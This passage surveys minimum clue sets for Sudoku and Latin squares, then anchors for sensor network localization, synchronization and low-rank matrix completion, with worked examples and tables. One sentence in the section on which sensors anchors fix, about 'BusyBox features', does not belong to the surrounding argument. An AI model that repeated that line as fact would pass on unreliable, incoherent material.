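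The two searches were not fully independent. The Taiwanese program was a modified version of the 2006 *checker*, and both teams worked from Fowler's representatives of the grid classes. But McGuire's team had by then rewritten *checker* from scratch, and each team devised its own way of dropping branches, the step where a mistake could most easily cause a search to miss a puzzle. If any 16-clue puzzles existed, each search would have had to miss all of them because of a separate mistake. Later authors treat the question as settled. *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016), a survey of algorithms, calls the result conclusive, and Eppstein and Zhang state the minimum of 17 without qualification.

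A formally verified proof would offer even more certainty. A small, well-tested program checks every logical step of such a proof, so readers don't have to trust the much larger program that carried out the search. Mathematicians have verified the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture this way, after ordinary computer proofs of both. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have done the same for the Sudoku theorem. The records of the original search would be little help, because they contain only the number of hitting sets and the running time for each grid. Anyone who wanted to check the individual branches would have to generate them again.

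There is still no proof that a person could read. The missing-digit argument excludes seven clues, and McGuire's team knew of no general argument that excludes eight. In 2008 a 17-year-old entered an attempted proof that 16 clues are too few in Germany's national science competition for schools, but the mathematician Sascha Kurz found a gap in it that is probably very hard to close. Even with computers, a group in Graz had excluded only 11 clues by the spring of 2008, and a year later it had done most of the work for 12.

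A short proof does exist for Latin squares, which have no blocks. *A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square* (Bean, 2026) shows that an n by n square with fewer than ⌊n²/4⌋ clues always has an even number of solutions, so it can't have exactly one. A 9 by 9 Latin square therefore needs at least 20 clues. The missing-digit argument for Sudoku also shows that the number of solutions is even, because swapping the two missing digits pairs each solution with another.

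Parity can't give the full answer for Sudoku in the same way, because it already fails on the 4 by 4 board, where the minimum is four clues. Take the four-clue puzzle with 1 in the top left corner, 2 at the end of the second row, 4 in the third row and 3 in the bottom row, and remove the 3. Exactly three solutions remain:

```
1 2 3 4      1 2 3 4      1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2      3 4 1 2      4 3 1 2
2 1 4 3      2 3 4 1      2 1 4 3
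4 3 2 1      4 1 2 3      3 4 2 1
```

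## Latin squares and grids that need many clues

Some Sudoku grids need only 17 clues, but they are rare. Royle's 17-clue puzzles cover about one in 118,000 of the essentially different grids, and Tjusila and colleagues take this as strong evidence that most grids need more than 17. Mathematicians know more about how the minimum number of clues varies among Latin squares.

A *Latin square* of order n is an n by n grid in which each of n symbols occurs exactly once in every row and column. The cells where two Latin squares of the same order differ form a *trade*. Within these cells, each row and column holds the same symbols in both squares, but in different places. The smallest possible trade is an *intercalate*, the four cells where two rows cross two columns and only two symbols appear, such as 1, 2 in one row and 2, 1 in the other.

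Swapping two rows of a Latin square always gives another Latin square, so every square of order n has a trade of 2n cells. *On the distances between Latin squares and the smallest defining set size* (Cavenagh and Ramadurai, 2016) proves that every square also has a trade of at most 8√n cells. In a square of order 10,000, that is at most 800 of the 100 million cells, whereas swapping two rows changes 20,000.

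### Nelder's conjecture

According to Bean's thesis *Critical Sets in Latin Squares and Associated Structures* (2001, posted online in 2026), the statistician John Nelder introduced critical sets in 1977 and asked how small and how large they can be. In 1979 he conjectured that the smallest critical set in any Latin square of order n has ⌊n²/4⌋ entries, a quarter of the cells, rounded down.

The *cyclic square*, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the left, has a critical set of this size. The clues form a triangle in the top left corner and another in the bottom right:

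```
clues          solution

1 2 . . .      1 2 3 4 5
2 . . . .      2 3 4 5 1
. . . . .      3 4 5 1 2
. . . . 3      4 5 1 2 3
. . . 3 4      5 1 2 3 4
```

The last cell of the first row must be 5, because its row already has 1 and 2 and its column has 3 and 4. The cell to its left must then be 4, and the next one 3. If we fill each row from right to left, starting with the top row and moving down, each empty cell has only one possible value when we reach it. The same order works for every n.

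Six clues in other positions rarely fix this square. Of the 177,100 ways to choose six of its cells, only 50 fix the square, according to a count in *Minimal and near-minimal critical sets in back-circulant latin squares* (Bate and van Rees, 2003).

Proving that no square of order n can have a smaller critical set was harder. Computer searches confirmed this for orders up to 8, but the lower bounds proved for large squares are far below n²/4. Cavenagh and Ramadurai showed that the minimum grows at least as fast as n^(3/2). Hatami and Qian (2016), in *Teaching dimension, VC dimension, and critical sets in Latin squares*, raised the lower bound to n²/10,000 for sufficiently large n. Their bound has the right rate of growth but is 2,500 times smaller than n²/4.

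In October 2026, Bean's theorem settled the conjecture for every n by showing that too few clues leave an even number of solutions. The proof fills each row separately with its missing symbols and records each placement as a pair, such as "column 3, symbol 5". A set of filled rows is a solution only if no pair occurs twice. Only the parity of the number of solutions matters, so identical terms cancel in twos. Steps that preserve the parity then replace the n by n table of pairs with one about half as wide and half as high.

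Each row of the square must still take a certain number of entries from the smaller table, and any term that uses the same entry twice drops out. With five clues in a 5 by 5 square, the rows need at least ten entries but the smaller table has only nine, so every term repeats an entry and drops out. The number of solutions is therefore even. With six clues, the rows may need only nine entries, so the argument no longer applies.

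Bean chose the problem and directed the work, but two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, generated much of the proof over three days. The theorem doesn't determine which squares reach the minimum. Bate and van Rees describe a further conjecture, true for orders up to 7, that only the cyclic square does.

### Solutions that need far more clues

Other Latin squares need more entries than the cyclic one. Squares of order 6 fall into 12 types, where two squares are the same type if rearranging rows, columns and symbols, or exchanging their roles, turns one into the other. *Defining sets which intersect each Latin trade at least twice* (Bean and Cavenagh, 2026) lists the smallest defining set for each type. It has 9 entries for one type, 10 for five types, 11 for five and 12 for one.

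Nobody can examine every large square in this way, but a counting argument shows that some solutions need many clues. In 9 by 9 Sudoku, there are about 1.88 × 10^12 ways to choose ten cells and 9^10 ways to fill them with digits, which makes about 6.55 × 10^21 sets of ten clues. Each set with a unique solution fixes only one grid, and there are 6.67 × 10^21 grids, so at least one grid needs 11 clues or more. This count also covers puzzles with fewer than ten clues, because adding correct digits turns each one into a ten-clue puzzle with the same solution. There are only about 1.01 × 10^20 sets of nine clues, so more than 98% of grids need at least ten.

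For ordinary Sudoku the argument stops at 11, because there are 57 times as many sets of 11 clues as there are grids. It becomes much stronger for large squares. Ghandehari, Hatami and Mahmoodian (2005), in *On the size of the minimum critical set of a Latin square*, use it to prove that some Latin squares of order n need at least

n² − (e + o(1))n^(5/3)

entries, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. They also prove that every square has a critical set with fewer than n² − (√π/2)n^(3/2) entries. To find a small defining set, they go through the cells in random order and keep an entry only if the earlier ones don't already force it. At order 1,000, the cyclic square needs 250,000 of its million entries, some squares need more than 700,000, and no square needs more than 972,000.

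Eppstein and Zhang use the same argument to show that nearly all large Sudoku grids need many clues. By a theorem of Peter Keevash, the number of completed grids of side N is roughly (N/e³)^(N²). The number of sets of m clues is at most 2^(N²) × N^m, because there are at most 2^(N²) ways to choose the cells and N digits for each. Comparing the logarithms of these numbers gives a bound for all but a fraction 1/2^(N²) of the grids. Apart from lower-order terms, the share of cells that must be clues is at least

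1 − 6.33/log₂ N.

This share approaches 1 very slowly. It is 37% for a side of 1,024 and 68% for a side of about a million. The formula gives no bound for sides below 81.

For ordinary Sudoku, Eppstein and Zhang instead construct grids that need many clues, by packing nine 3 by 3 Latin squares into each:

```
1 2 3   6 4 5   8 9 7
5 6 4   7 9 8   3 1 2
9 7 8   2 1 3   4 6 5

3 1 2   4 5 6   7 8 9
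4 5 6   9 8 7   2 3 1
8 9 7   1 3 2   6 5 4

2 3 1   5 6 4   9 7 8
6 4 5   8 7 9   1 2 3
7 8 9   3 2 1   5 4 6
```

In the first three columns, the 1s, 2s and 3s all lie in rows 1, 4 and 7, where they form a Latin square. If only one of those nine cells were a clue, swapping the other two digits would give a second solution, so the small square needs at least two clues. The grid consists of nine such squares, so it needs at least 18. McGuire and colleagues had used this reasoning for a single grid, and the construction extends it to about 2.5 × 10^15 grids. The minimum doesn't vary much among 9 by 9 grids, since every one has a valid puzzle with at most 21 clues.

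The number of clues a grid needs varies more on a 16 by 16 board. One Latin square of order 4 needs five clues, one more than the cyclic square. Eppstein and Zhang pack 16 copies of it into a grid, which needs at least 80 clues. The conjectured minimum over all 16 by 16 grids is 56.

Counting shows that there are too few small sets of clues for every grid to have one that determines it, but a few grids could still have very small sets. For Sudoku grids of side N, the best proven lower bound on the number of clues that covers every grid grows only in proportion to N, while mathematicians conjecture that the true minimum grows in proportion to N².

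### Teaching dimension

Learning theorists study the same minimum as a teaching problem. A teacher knows the correct rule and chooses examples for a student who may adopt any rule that fits them. The *teaching dimension* is the fewest examples that leave only the correct rule (*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, 2025). For Latin squares, the examples are entries and the rule is the completed square. Bean's theorem gives the number for the square of each order that needs the fewest entries, and the bounds of Ghandehari and colleagues concern the square that needs the most.

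The number of facts needed can vary just as much in simpler problems. Suppose a student has to learn which of ten tasks must come before which others. If the tasks form a single sequence, nine examples are enough, each showing that one task comes before the next. If the tasks can be done in any order, the teacher has to rule out all 90 ordered pairs, because any pair left out could be the only requirement. *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (2026) shows that, in general, the number of examples grows in proportion to n for a sequence of n items, and to n² when no item has to precede another.

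A teacher needs fewer examples if they know how the student chooses among the rules that fit those examples. A support vector machine, for instance, separates two groups of points with the boundary that stays as far as possible from both. Two examples are enough to teach it any straight boundary, even though infinitely many other boundaries separate the two points. A student that used a different method could learn the wrong boundary from the same examples.

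A teacher must know the solution to find the smallest set of examples that determines it. Someone who doesn't know the solution can't even tell how large that set is. For a Latin square of order 1,000, it might have 250,000 entries or more than 700,000, depending on the square.

### Lost anchors and false anchors

Bean and Cavenagh call a defining set *k-strong* if it still fixes the square when any k − 1 of its entries are removed. By the hitting equivalence, this means every trade contains at least k of the set's entries. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (2026) introduces a similar measure for Sudoku, the "minimum clue-deletion margin".

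For the cyclic square of even order n, Bean and Cavenagh prove that the smallest k-strong set has kn²/4 entries when k is 1, 2, 3 or 4. No smaller set is possible because the square splits into n²/4 intercalates that share no cell, and a k-strong set must contain at least k entries from each. The square also splits into four critical sets of n²/4 entries each, and the union of any k of them has at least k entries in every trade, so it is k-strong. Protecting against each further lost entry therefore requires another n²/4 entries, as many as the original critical set, and k = 4 requires the whole square.

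Protection can be much cheaper when n is odd. In the 5 by 5 cyclic square, adding three clues to the six in the corners is enough to protect against the loss of any one clue:

```
1 2 . . .
2 . . 5 .
. 4 . . .
. . 1 . 3
. . . 3 4
```

A false anchor can do more harm than a lost one, because it can lead to a wrong solution without causing a contradiction. In a 3 by 3 Latin square, a 1 in the top left corner and a 2 in the bottom right fix the square on the left below. If someone records the 2 as a 3, the clues fix the square on the right, which is wrong in six of its nine cells:

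```
true square    square from the false clue

1 2 3          1 3 2
2 3 1          3 2 1
3 1 2          2 1 3
```

Adding the 3 in the centre as a third clue makes the set 2-strong. The same mistake now leaves no solution, so a solver can tell that something is wrong but not which clue is false, because changing any one of the three would remove the contradiction.

Bean and Cavenagh consider only lost entries, but their condition also shows how many false entries a set can tolerate. Any other square differs from the true one in at least k of the anchored cells. If f anchors are false, the true square conflicts with f of the recorded values, and every other square conflicts with at least k − f. If f is less than k, no square fits all the anchors, so the error can be detected. If f is less than k/2, the true square also has the fewest conflicts, so it can be identified. The table gives the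 size of the smallest k-strong set for two cyclic squares.

| k | Lost anchors tolerated, or false ones detected | False anchors corrected | Entries, order 4 | Entries, order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 15 |

In most large Latin squares, two false values can't always be corrected, even if every cell is anchored. Most of these squares contain an intercalate, a 2×2 subsquare with only two symbols, so k is at most 4. Suppose the top two cells of an intercalate contain 1 and 2, but someone records them as 2 and 1. The recorded values then differ in two cells from the true square and in two cells from the square with the intercalate's 1s and 2s swapped, so the rules of Latin squares give no reason to prefer either one.

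## Anchors in sensor localization and synchronization

A Sudoku clue gives the value of one cell, but in other problems the data only relate the unknowns to one another. For example, the distances between all the towns in a country are enough to draw an accurate map, but they don't determine which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image. A *global symmetry* is a change to the whole solution that preserves all the relations in the data, such as turning the map or flipping every answer in a component of the agree/disagree model.

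This matters for wireless sensor networks, which often need the positions of their sensors. Satellite positioning uses power and often fails indoors, so *A Theory of Network Localization* (Aspnes, Eren and colleagues, 2004) studies networks in which only a few sensors, called anchors, have known positions. The others measure distances to their neighbours.

### Why the plane needs three anchors

Shifting, turning or reflecting a whole layout changes no distances, so the new layout also fits the distances. Its difference set is the set of sensors that moved. A shift moves every sensor, a turn moves all but at most one, and a reflection moves all except those on the mirror line. By the hitting equivalence, the anchors must include a sensor from each of these sets, so they can't all lie on one line, and the plane needs at least three. Three-dimensional space needs four that are not in one plane,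 and d dimensions need d + 1.

If the only anchors are at (0, 0) and (6, 0), for example, moving every sensor from height y to height −y leaves all the distances unchanged. Measuring more distances therefore can't determine which layout is correct.

### Rigid and globally rigid networks

Three anchors fix where a shape lies and which way it faces, but the distances must still determine the shape. With a third anchor at (0, 8), a sensor at (3, 4) is 5 units from each anchor. If we know only its distances to the first two anchors, it could be at (3, 4) or (3, −4), where the circles of radius 5 around those anchors meet.

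The sensor can't move gradually from one position to the other without changing a known distance. These four points are *rigid*, which means that no continuous movement changes their shape while preserving the known distances. Points are *globally rigid* if only one shape fits the known distances, apart from shifts, turns and reflections. These four are not globally rigid, because both sensor positions fit. Measuring the third distance makes them globally rigid, because (3, −4) is about 12.4 units from the third anchor instead of 5.

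Aspnes and colleagues prove that, with three anchors not on a line, the distances determine a unique solution if and only if the network is globally rigid. The distances between anchors count as known because they follow from the anchors' positions.

Counting degrees of freedom gives the minimum number of distances needed to make a network rigid. In the plane, n points have 2n degrees of freedom, one for each coordinate. Three of these, two for shifting the whole layout and one for turning it, do not affect the distances between points. Each known distance removes at most one of the rest, so rigidity requires at least 2n − 3 distances, or five for four points.

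A network of n points in the plane can have 2n − 3 known distances and still not be rigid. Singer and Cucuringu's *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory*, which carries these ideas over to matrices, gives an example with five points. Six distances link the first four points to one another, and a seventh links the fifth point to one of them. The total is 2 × 5 − 3, but the fifth point can still circle its neighbour. Five distances would have been enough to make the first four points rigid, so the sixth is redundant. Laman's theorem says that a network in the plane is generically rigid exactly when it contains 2n − 3 distances with none of them redundant, meaning that any k ≥ 2 of the points have at most 2k − 3 of these distances among them.

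Global rigidity requires more. In the plane, a network of at least four points is generically globally rigid exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It is 3-connected, so removing any two points leaves the others connected. Otherwise we could reflect one part of the network in the line through those two points and leave the rest in place.
- It stays rigid after the loss of any one distance. Otherwise the network can bend once we ignore that distance, and it reaches a different shape in which the distance has its old value again.

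Hendrickson proved that both conditions are necessary, and Jackson and Jordán proved that they are sufficient (surveyed in Jackson and Jordán 2008, *Graph theoretic techniques in the analysis of uniquely localizable sensor networks*). Two triangles, with each corner of one joined to a different corner of the other, show why the second condition matters. This network is 3-connected and has nine distances, exactly 2 × 6 − 3. If one of the joining distances is removed, one triangle can swing relative to the other until the two corners it joined are again the original distance apart, which gives a second solution.

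In three dimensions, the corresponding conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a network of ten points in two groups of five, with a known distance between every two points from different groups, meets the conditions but is not globally rigid. *Characterizing globally linked pairs in graphs* (Jordán and Tanigawa, 2026) describes the characterization for three or more dimensions as a major open question.

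### Locating sensors one at a time

*Trilateration* locates sensors one at a time. It starts with three anchors and finds a sensor with known distances to three located points that are not on a line. Two of the distances leave two possible positions, and the third rules one out. The new sensor can then be used to locate others. Any network that can be fully located this way is globally rigid.

Each new sensor adds three distances, so the total for n points is 3n − 6, including the three distances between the initial anchors. The smallest globally rigid networks have 2n − 2 distances. For 1,000 points, that is 2,994 distances compared with 1,998.

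*Theory of Semidefinite Programming for Sensor Network Localization* (So and Ye, 2004) gives an example that trilateration can't solve. The anchors are at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.4), and the sensors are P, at (0, 0.5), and Q, at (0.6, 0.7). The known distances are from P to the first two anchors, from Q to the last two, and from P to Q, which is 0.63. The anchor distances alone leave two possible positions for each sensor. The table shows how far apart the sensors would be for each combination of positions.

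| | Q at (0.6, 0.7) | Q at (0.47, 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| P at (0, 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| P at (0, −0.5) | 1.34 | 1.20 |

Only the true pair of positions fits, so the solution is unique, but finding it requires considering both sensors together. In a large network, the number of combinations can double with each sensor, and the solution can be very hard to find even when it is unique.

So and Ye avoid trying the combinations by allowing positions outside the plane, which turns the task into a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. They prove that the method finds the true positions if and only if no other solution exists in any number of dimensions. It fails in the example above because P at (0, 0.36, 0.35) and Q at (0.47, 0.61, 0) also fit all the distances. Only the requirement that the sensors lie in the plane excludes these positions, and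 the method drops that requirement.

Extra dimensions can also help. Criscitiello, McRae and colleagues (2025) show in *Sensor network localization has a benign landscape after low-dimensional relaxation* that a method that improves a layout step by step can get stuck in a wrong one, even when it has every distance. They prove that enough extra dimensions remove these false stopping points in two settings where all distances are known.

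Jackson and Jordán report that a large random network in which every point has exactly four known distances is almost certainly globally rigid. With n points, such a network has 2n distances, only two more than the minimum needed for global rigidity. Real sensor networks are not random in this way, because sensors usually measure distances only to nearby sensors. For these networks, Aspnes and colleagues show that if a network stays connected after the loss of any one sensor, doubling the measurement range makes it globally rigid.

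### Which sensors the anchors fix

If we can't measure more distances, we may need more than three anchors. *Uniquely Localizable Networks with Few Anchors* (Fekete and Jordán, 2006) gives an example with six sensors, A to F. We know all six distances among A, B, C and D, as well as the distances from D to E and from E to F.

Every sensor that is not an anchor needs at least three known distances, so E and F must be anchors. Adding A as a third anchor is not enough, because D then has known distances to only two anchors, A and E, which leave two possible positions. If B is also an anchor, D has distances to three anchors, and C can be located from A, B and D. The minimum is therefore four anchors. For networks in general, Fekete and Jordán's algorithm quickly finds a sufficient set of anchors at most three times the minimum size, and Jackson and Jordán report a later algorithm that reduces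 the factor to 2.5.

Anchors that don't fix the whole network may still fix part of it, as with the backbone. In March 2026, Jordán and Tanigawa showed exactly which sensors a set of anchors fixes in the plane, settling a conjecture from 2006. There must be at least three anchors, and the sensor and all the anchors must lie in one part of the network where any two distances belong to a set that is rigid and stays rigid without any one of its distances, but not without any two. Within that part, three paths with no intermediate points in common must lead from the sensor to each anchor. A computer can test these conditions efficiently from the list of which distances are known, without their values.

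A sensor that passes this test has only one possible position in every generic layout, but one that fails may still have only one in some layouts. Jackson and Jordán give a network in which the same links and anchors fix a sensor's position for some distances but not for others. Similarly, the value of an anchor affected how many BusyBox features it fixed.

### Clocks, jigsaws and a common shift

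Other types of measurement leave different symmetries unresolved. Compass directions between sensors determine neither the position nor the scale of the layout. Jackson and Jordán note that two anchors are then enough in any number of dimensions, provided the directions determine the shape. Angles between links leave position, scale and orientation undetermined, as *Equivalent Graphical Conditions for Angle Rigidity and Angle-Based Network Localization* (2026) explains.

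Many problems leave only one common shift undetermined. *Group synchronization* is the task of estimating unknown quantities from comparisons between pairs of them. *Improved Computational Lower Bound of Estimation for Multi-Frequency Group Synchronization* (2026) lists clocks in a network and the orientations of molecules in electron microscope images among the applications of group synchronization.

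Suppose clock B is five minutes ahead of clock A, and clock C is two minutes behind B. If A shows 12:00, B shows 12:05 and C shows 12:03. If A shows 1:00 instead, the other two also move forward by an hour and the comparisons still hold. *Dynamic angular synchronization under smoothness constraints* (2024) explains that exact comparisons determine all the unknowns in a component up to such a shift, so one anchor per component is again enough.

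The table gives the fewest anchors that can remove each symmetry, assuming that the relations determine everything else.

| Data | What remains open | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Distances in the plane | position, orientation, reflection | 3, not on a line |
| Directions in the plane | position, scale | 2 |
| Clockwise angles in the plane | position, orientation, scale | 2 |
| Differences between clocks | a common shift | 1 |
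| Agree/disagree relations | a common flip | 1 |

No amount of relational data reduces these numbers. *JigSync* (Pahari, Aich Roy and Bhattacharya, 2026) proves this for square-grid jigsaws whose pieces arrive in unknown orientations. Its program estimates how pairs of pieces lie relative to each other and combines the estimates into a layout, but the whole picture could still face any of four ways. Comparing how well the four fit the estimates cannot identify the right one, because turning the layout and the estimated displacements together leaves the size of every error unchanged. All four therefore fit equally well, however many pairs the program compares and however noisy the estimates are.

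In their tests, the four errors agreed to at least ten decimal places, so rounding determined the choice. Pahari and colleagues therefore train a model to judge which way up a piece goes from its picture alone, which gives them an anchor from outside the comparisons. On benchmark puzzles with upright pieces, the model was right about 94% of the time.

### When some relations are false

Now suppose that each agree/disagree relation is false with probability e, independently of the others, and that each pair of statements has a relation with the same probability. Write the average number of relations per statement as a log n, using the natural logarithm. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Achieving Exact Cluster Recovery Threshold via Semidefinite Programming*, prove that an efficient method recovers every answer, up to a common flip, with probability approaching 1 as n grows if

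a(√(1 − e) − √e)² > 1.

If the left side is less than 1, the probability that any method succeeds approaches zero.

The condition comes from statements with too many false relations. If at least half of a statement's relations are false, an assignment that flips only that statement fits the data at least as well as the true one. This happens to a given statement with probability roughly n to the power −a(√(1 − e) − √e)², so the expected number of such statements is n times that, which shrinks to zero only when the condition holds. Without errors, the condition becomes a > 1, the point at which a random graph becomes connected, and the only statements that cause trouble are those with no relations.

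For e = 0.1, the difference between the square roots is 0.632 and its square is 0.4, so a must exceed 2.5. With 1,000 statements, log n is 6.9, so each statement needs about 17 relations on average instead of 7. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so the figures for 1,000 statements are approximate.

| False relations | Smallest a | Relations per statement, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 6.9 |
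| 1% | 1.25 | 8.6 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 5 | 34.5 |
| 30% | 12 | 82.7 |

As e approaches one half, the relations become close to coin tosses and the number needed grows without limit. Abbe and colleagues had found that a must exceed about 2/(1 − 2e)² in this range, but their guarantee for an efficient method required up to twice as many relations. Hajek and colleagues closed this gap and found the exact condition for every error rate below one half.

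Recovering every answer takes many more relations than doing better than chance. In large networks, doing better than chance takes an average of only 1/(1 − 2e)² relations per statement, where e is the error rate, according to results that Hajek and colleagues cite. At an error rate of 10%, this average is about 1.6, and it doesn't grow with the number of statements.

The relations can't reveal a false anchor, even when there are enough of them to reveal every false relation. If the only anchor is wrong, all 1,000 answers will be wrong, but they will fit the relations exactly as well as the true answers do.

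## Which patterns of known entries determine a low-rank matrix

Each known entry of a low-rank matrix relates a row to a column, much as each measured distance in a sensor network relates two sensors. In a matrix of rank r, we can give every row and every column a list of r numbers, its *coordinates*, so that each entry is the *inner product* of its row's coordinates and its column's. To find the inner product, we multiply the first coordinates together, then the second, and so on, and add the results. For example, a row with coordinates (1, 2) and a column with coordinates (3, 4) give the entry 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11.

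An m by n matrix of rank r has r(m + n) coordinates, but many choices of coordinates give the same matrix. For rank one, doubling every row's coordinate and halving every column's changes no entry. For rank r, we can transform the rows' coordinates by any invertible r by r matrix and undo the transformation in the columns' coordinates. Specifying the transformation takes r² numbers, so the matrix has r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom, the same count as before. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5, this is 10,000 − 25 = 9,975, just under 1% of the million entries. Each known entry removes at most one degree of freedom, so knowing fewer entries than there are degrees of freedom generically leaves infinitely many completions.

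### The right number in the wrong places

Suppose we know 999 rows of that matrix completely but only four entries of the last row. The last row is a combination of five of the others, and four entries give only four equations for the five coefficients, so the matrix has infinitely many completions even though we know 999,004 of its entries.

If the last row had five known entries, the other rows would determine the rest of it, but we would learn nothing about the other rows from those five entries, because five coefficients can match any five numbers. Nicklasson and Tsakiris (2025) prove in *The Determinantal Matroid* that deleting any row or column with exactly r known entries does not affect whether the pattern gives a unique completion.

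Knowing many entries in every row is not enough either. Suppose we know the top left and bottom right quarters of the matrix, each 500 by 500, which is half of all the entries. Each quarter also has rank 5, so its 250,000 entries have only 5 × 995 = 4,975 degrees of freedom. Together the two quarters give 9,950 independent facts, 25 fewer than we need to determine the matrix. The missing 25 numbers describe how the coordinates in one quarter relate to those in the other. Another 25 entries are enough if they form a 5 by 5 square in the top right quarter. If they all lay in one row of that quarter, five of them would determine the other 20.

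In general, a block of a rows and b columns can supply at most r(a + b − r) independent facts, and any further known entries in it are redundant. Redundancy can also arise without an overfilled block. Nicklasson and Tsakiris give a 5 by 5 pattern for rank 2 with 16 known entries, exactly the required number, and at least three in every row and column. Here is the pattern with numbers filled in:

```
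known             one completion    another

3  7  1  .  .     3  7  1  5  9     3  7  1  3  5
4 10  1  .  .     4 10  1  7 13     4 10  1  4  7
1  1  .  1  1     1  1  1  1  1     1  1  1  1  1
.  .  1  3  5     2  4  1  3  5     3  7  1  3  5
.  .  1  9 17     5 13  1  9 17     9 25  1  9 17
```

The centre entry belongs to two 3 by 3 blocks, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. In a matrix of rank 2, every 3 by 3 block has determinant zero, so each block forces the centre to be 1. Because the known entries fix the centre twice, they contain at most 15 independent facts, and one degree of freedom remains. The redundancy is still useful, because if the two blocks had given different values for the centre, we would know that the matrix does not have rank 2.

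### Connected graphs and rank one

We can represent a pattern of known entries as a graph with a dot for each row and each column, and a link between a row and a column whenever we know the entry where they cross. Singer and Cucuringu note that the known entries determine a rank-one matrix without zeros exactly when this graph is connected.

In a rank-one matrix, every row and column has a single coordinate, and each entry is the product of its row's and column's coordinates. If the graph is connected, we can set the first row's coordinate to 1, because rescaling doesn't change the matrix. Dividing a known entry by one of its coordinates gives the other, so we can find every coordinate by following the graph's edges, as we did with the agree/disagree statements. If the graph is not connected, we can double the row coordinates in one component and halve its column coordinates. This preserves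 all the known entries but changes the entries that join this component to the rest, so a second matrix also fits the known entries.

In this example, five entries connect all six rows and columns:

```
2   6   .
.  15  10
.   .   6
```

The path from row 3 to column 1 passes through the entries 6, 10, 15, 6 and 2. Alternately dividing and multiplying these entries gives the bottom left entry, 6 ÷ 10 × 15 ÷ 6 × 2 = 3. Connecting m + n dots takes at least m + n − 1 links, which is also the number of degrees of freedom in a rank-one matrix.

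Symmetric matrices need one more condition. In a symmetric matrix, the entry in row i and column j equals the entry in row j and column i. If the matrix is also *positive semidefinite*, row i and column i can share the same coordinates, so the graph needs only one dot for each index. Suppose a 3 by 3 matrix of this kind has rank one, and we know that entry (1, 2) is 6 and entry (2, 3) is 15. The graph is connected, but these entries don't determine entry (1, 3). The coordinates 2, 3 and 5 make it 10, the coordinates 4, 1.5 and 10 make it 40, and other coordinates fit too.

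The same doubling and halving works whenever the dots split into two groups with links only between the groups. A graph splits this way exactly when it has no cycle of odd length. If we also know that the entry for 1 and 3 is 10, the three links form a triangle, and the square of the first coordinate must be 6 × 10 ÷ 15 = 4. The coordinates are then 2, 3 and 5, or their negatives, which give the same matrix. A known diagonal entry links a dot to itself and counts as an odd cycle of length one. Singer and Cucuringu prove that the known entries determine a symmetric rank-one matrix exactly when the graph is connected and has an odd cycle.

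A row-column graph never has an odd cycle, but a rectangular matrix can be determined without one. Each entry is the product of a row's coordinate and a column's, so doubling all the row coordinates and halving all the column coordinates leaves the matrix unchanged.

### Testing a pattern with random numbers

For higher ranks, Singer and Cucuringu adapt a test from the theory of rigid networks, with inner products in place of distances. Suppose row i has coordinates uᵢ and column j has coordinates vⱼ, and let them change by small amounts aᵢ and bⱼ. To a first approximation, their entry stays the same if

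aᵢ · vⱼ + uᵢ · bⱼ = 0,

where the dot stands for the inner product. Each known entry gives one such linear equation. The table of coefficients is the *Jacobian* of the known entries, which Singer and Cucuringu call the completion matrix.

The equations always have r² independent solutions, which correspond to the changes of coordinates that leave the matrix unchanged. If there are no other independent solutions, r(m + n − r) of the equations are independent and the number of completions is generically finite. Otherwise, it is generically infinite.

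Take the rank-one matrix with rows (2, 6) and (5, 15), and suppose that we don't know the 15. The rows have coordinates 2 and 5 and the columns 1 and 3, so the coefficients are:

| Known entry | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

These three equations are independent, and three are required. Changing the first column's coordinate to 0 gives the matrix with rows (0, 6) and (0, 15). The first and third equations become 2b₁ = 0 and 5b₁ = 0, so only two of the three equations are independent, and the missing entry can take any value, as we saw earlier.

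The number of independent equations is the same for almost all choices of the matrix's coordinates, so Singer and Cucuringu pick coordinates at random in place of the true ones, which are unknown. Their test therefore needs only the positions of the known entries and the rank. On an ordinary computer of about 2010, it took 18 seconds for a 10,133 by 10,133 matrix of rank 2 with 264,370 known entries.

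### Finitely many completions, or just one

A pattern is *finitely completable* if it generically leaves finitely many completions of the given rank, and *uniquely completable* if it leaves exactly one. The two properties are equivalent for rectangular matrices of rank one, but they can differ even for a 2 by 2 symmetric matrix of rank one. For example, if the diagonal entries are 4 and 9, the two equal off-diagonal entries can be 6 or −6.

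Singer and Cucuringu give an example of rank 2, in which x is unknown:

```
1   2   x
2   5   8
x   8  13
```

Since the determinant must be zero, 5x² − 32x + 51 = 0, so x is 3 or 3.4. The Jacobian test can't distinguish this case from a unique completion, because it checks only whether x can change gradually while the determinant stays zero, and in both cases x can't.

A stronger version of the Jacobian test can establish uniqueness. *Sufficient conditions for the bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (Garamvölgyi, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for rank 2 or higher, a pattern is uniquely completable if it remains finitely completable whichever single row or column is removed. Running the Jacobian test 2,000 times, with a different row or column left out each time, checks this condition for a 1,000 by 1,000 table.

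Some uniquely completable patterns fail this stronger test. Singer and Cucuringu describe one for 4 by 4 matrices of rank 2, where x marks a known entry:

```
x . x x
. x x x
. x x x
x x x x
```

Each of the three missing entries lies in a 3 by 3 block whose other eight entries are known, and the block's determinant must be zero, which fixes the missing entry. Without the bottom row, only nine known entries remain, but a 3 by 4 matrix of rank 2 needs ten.

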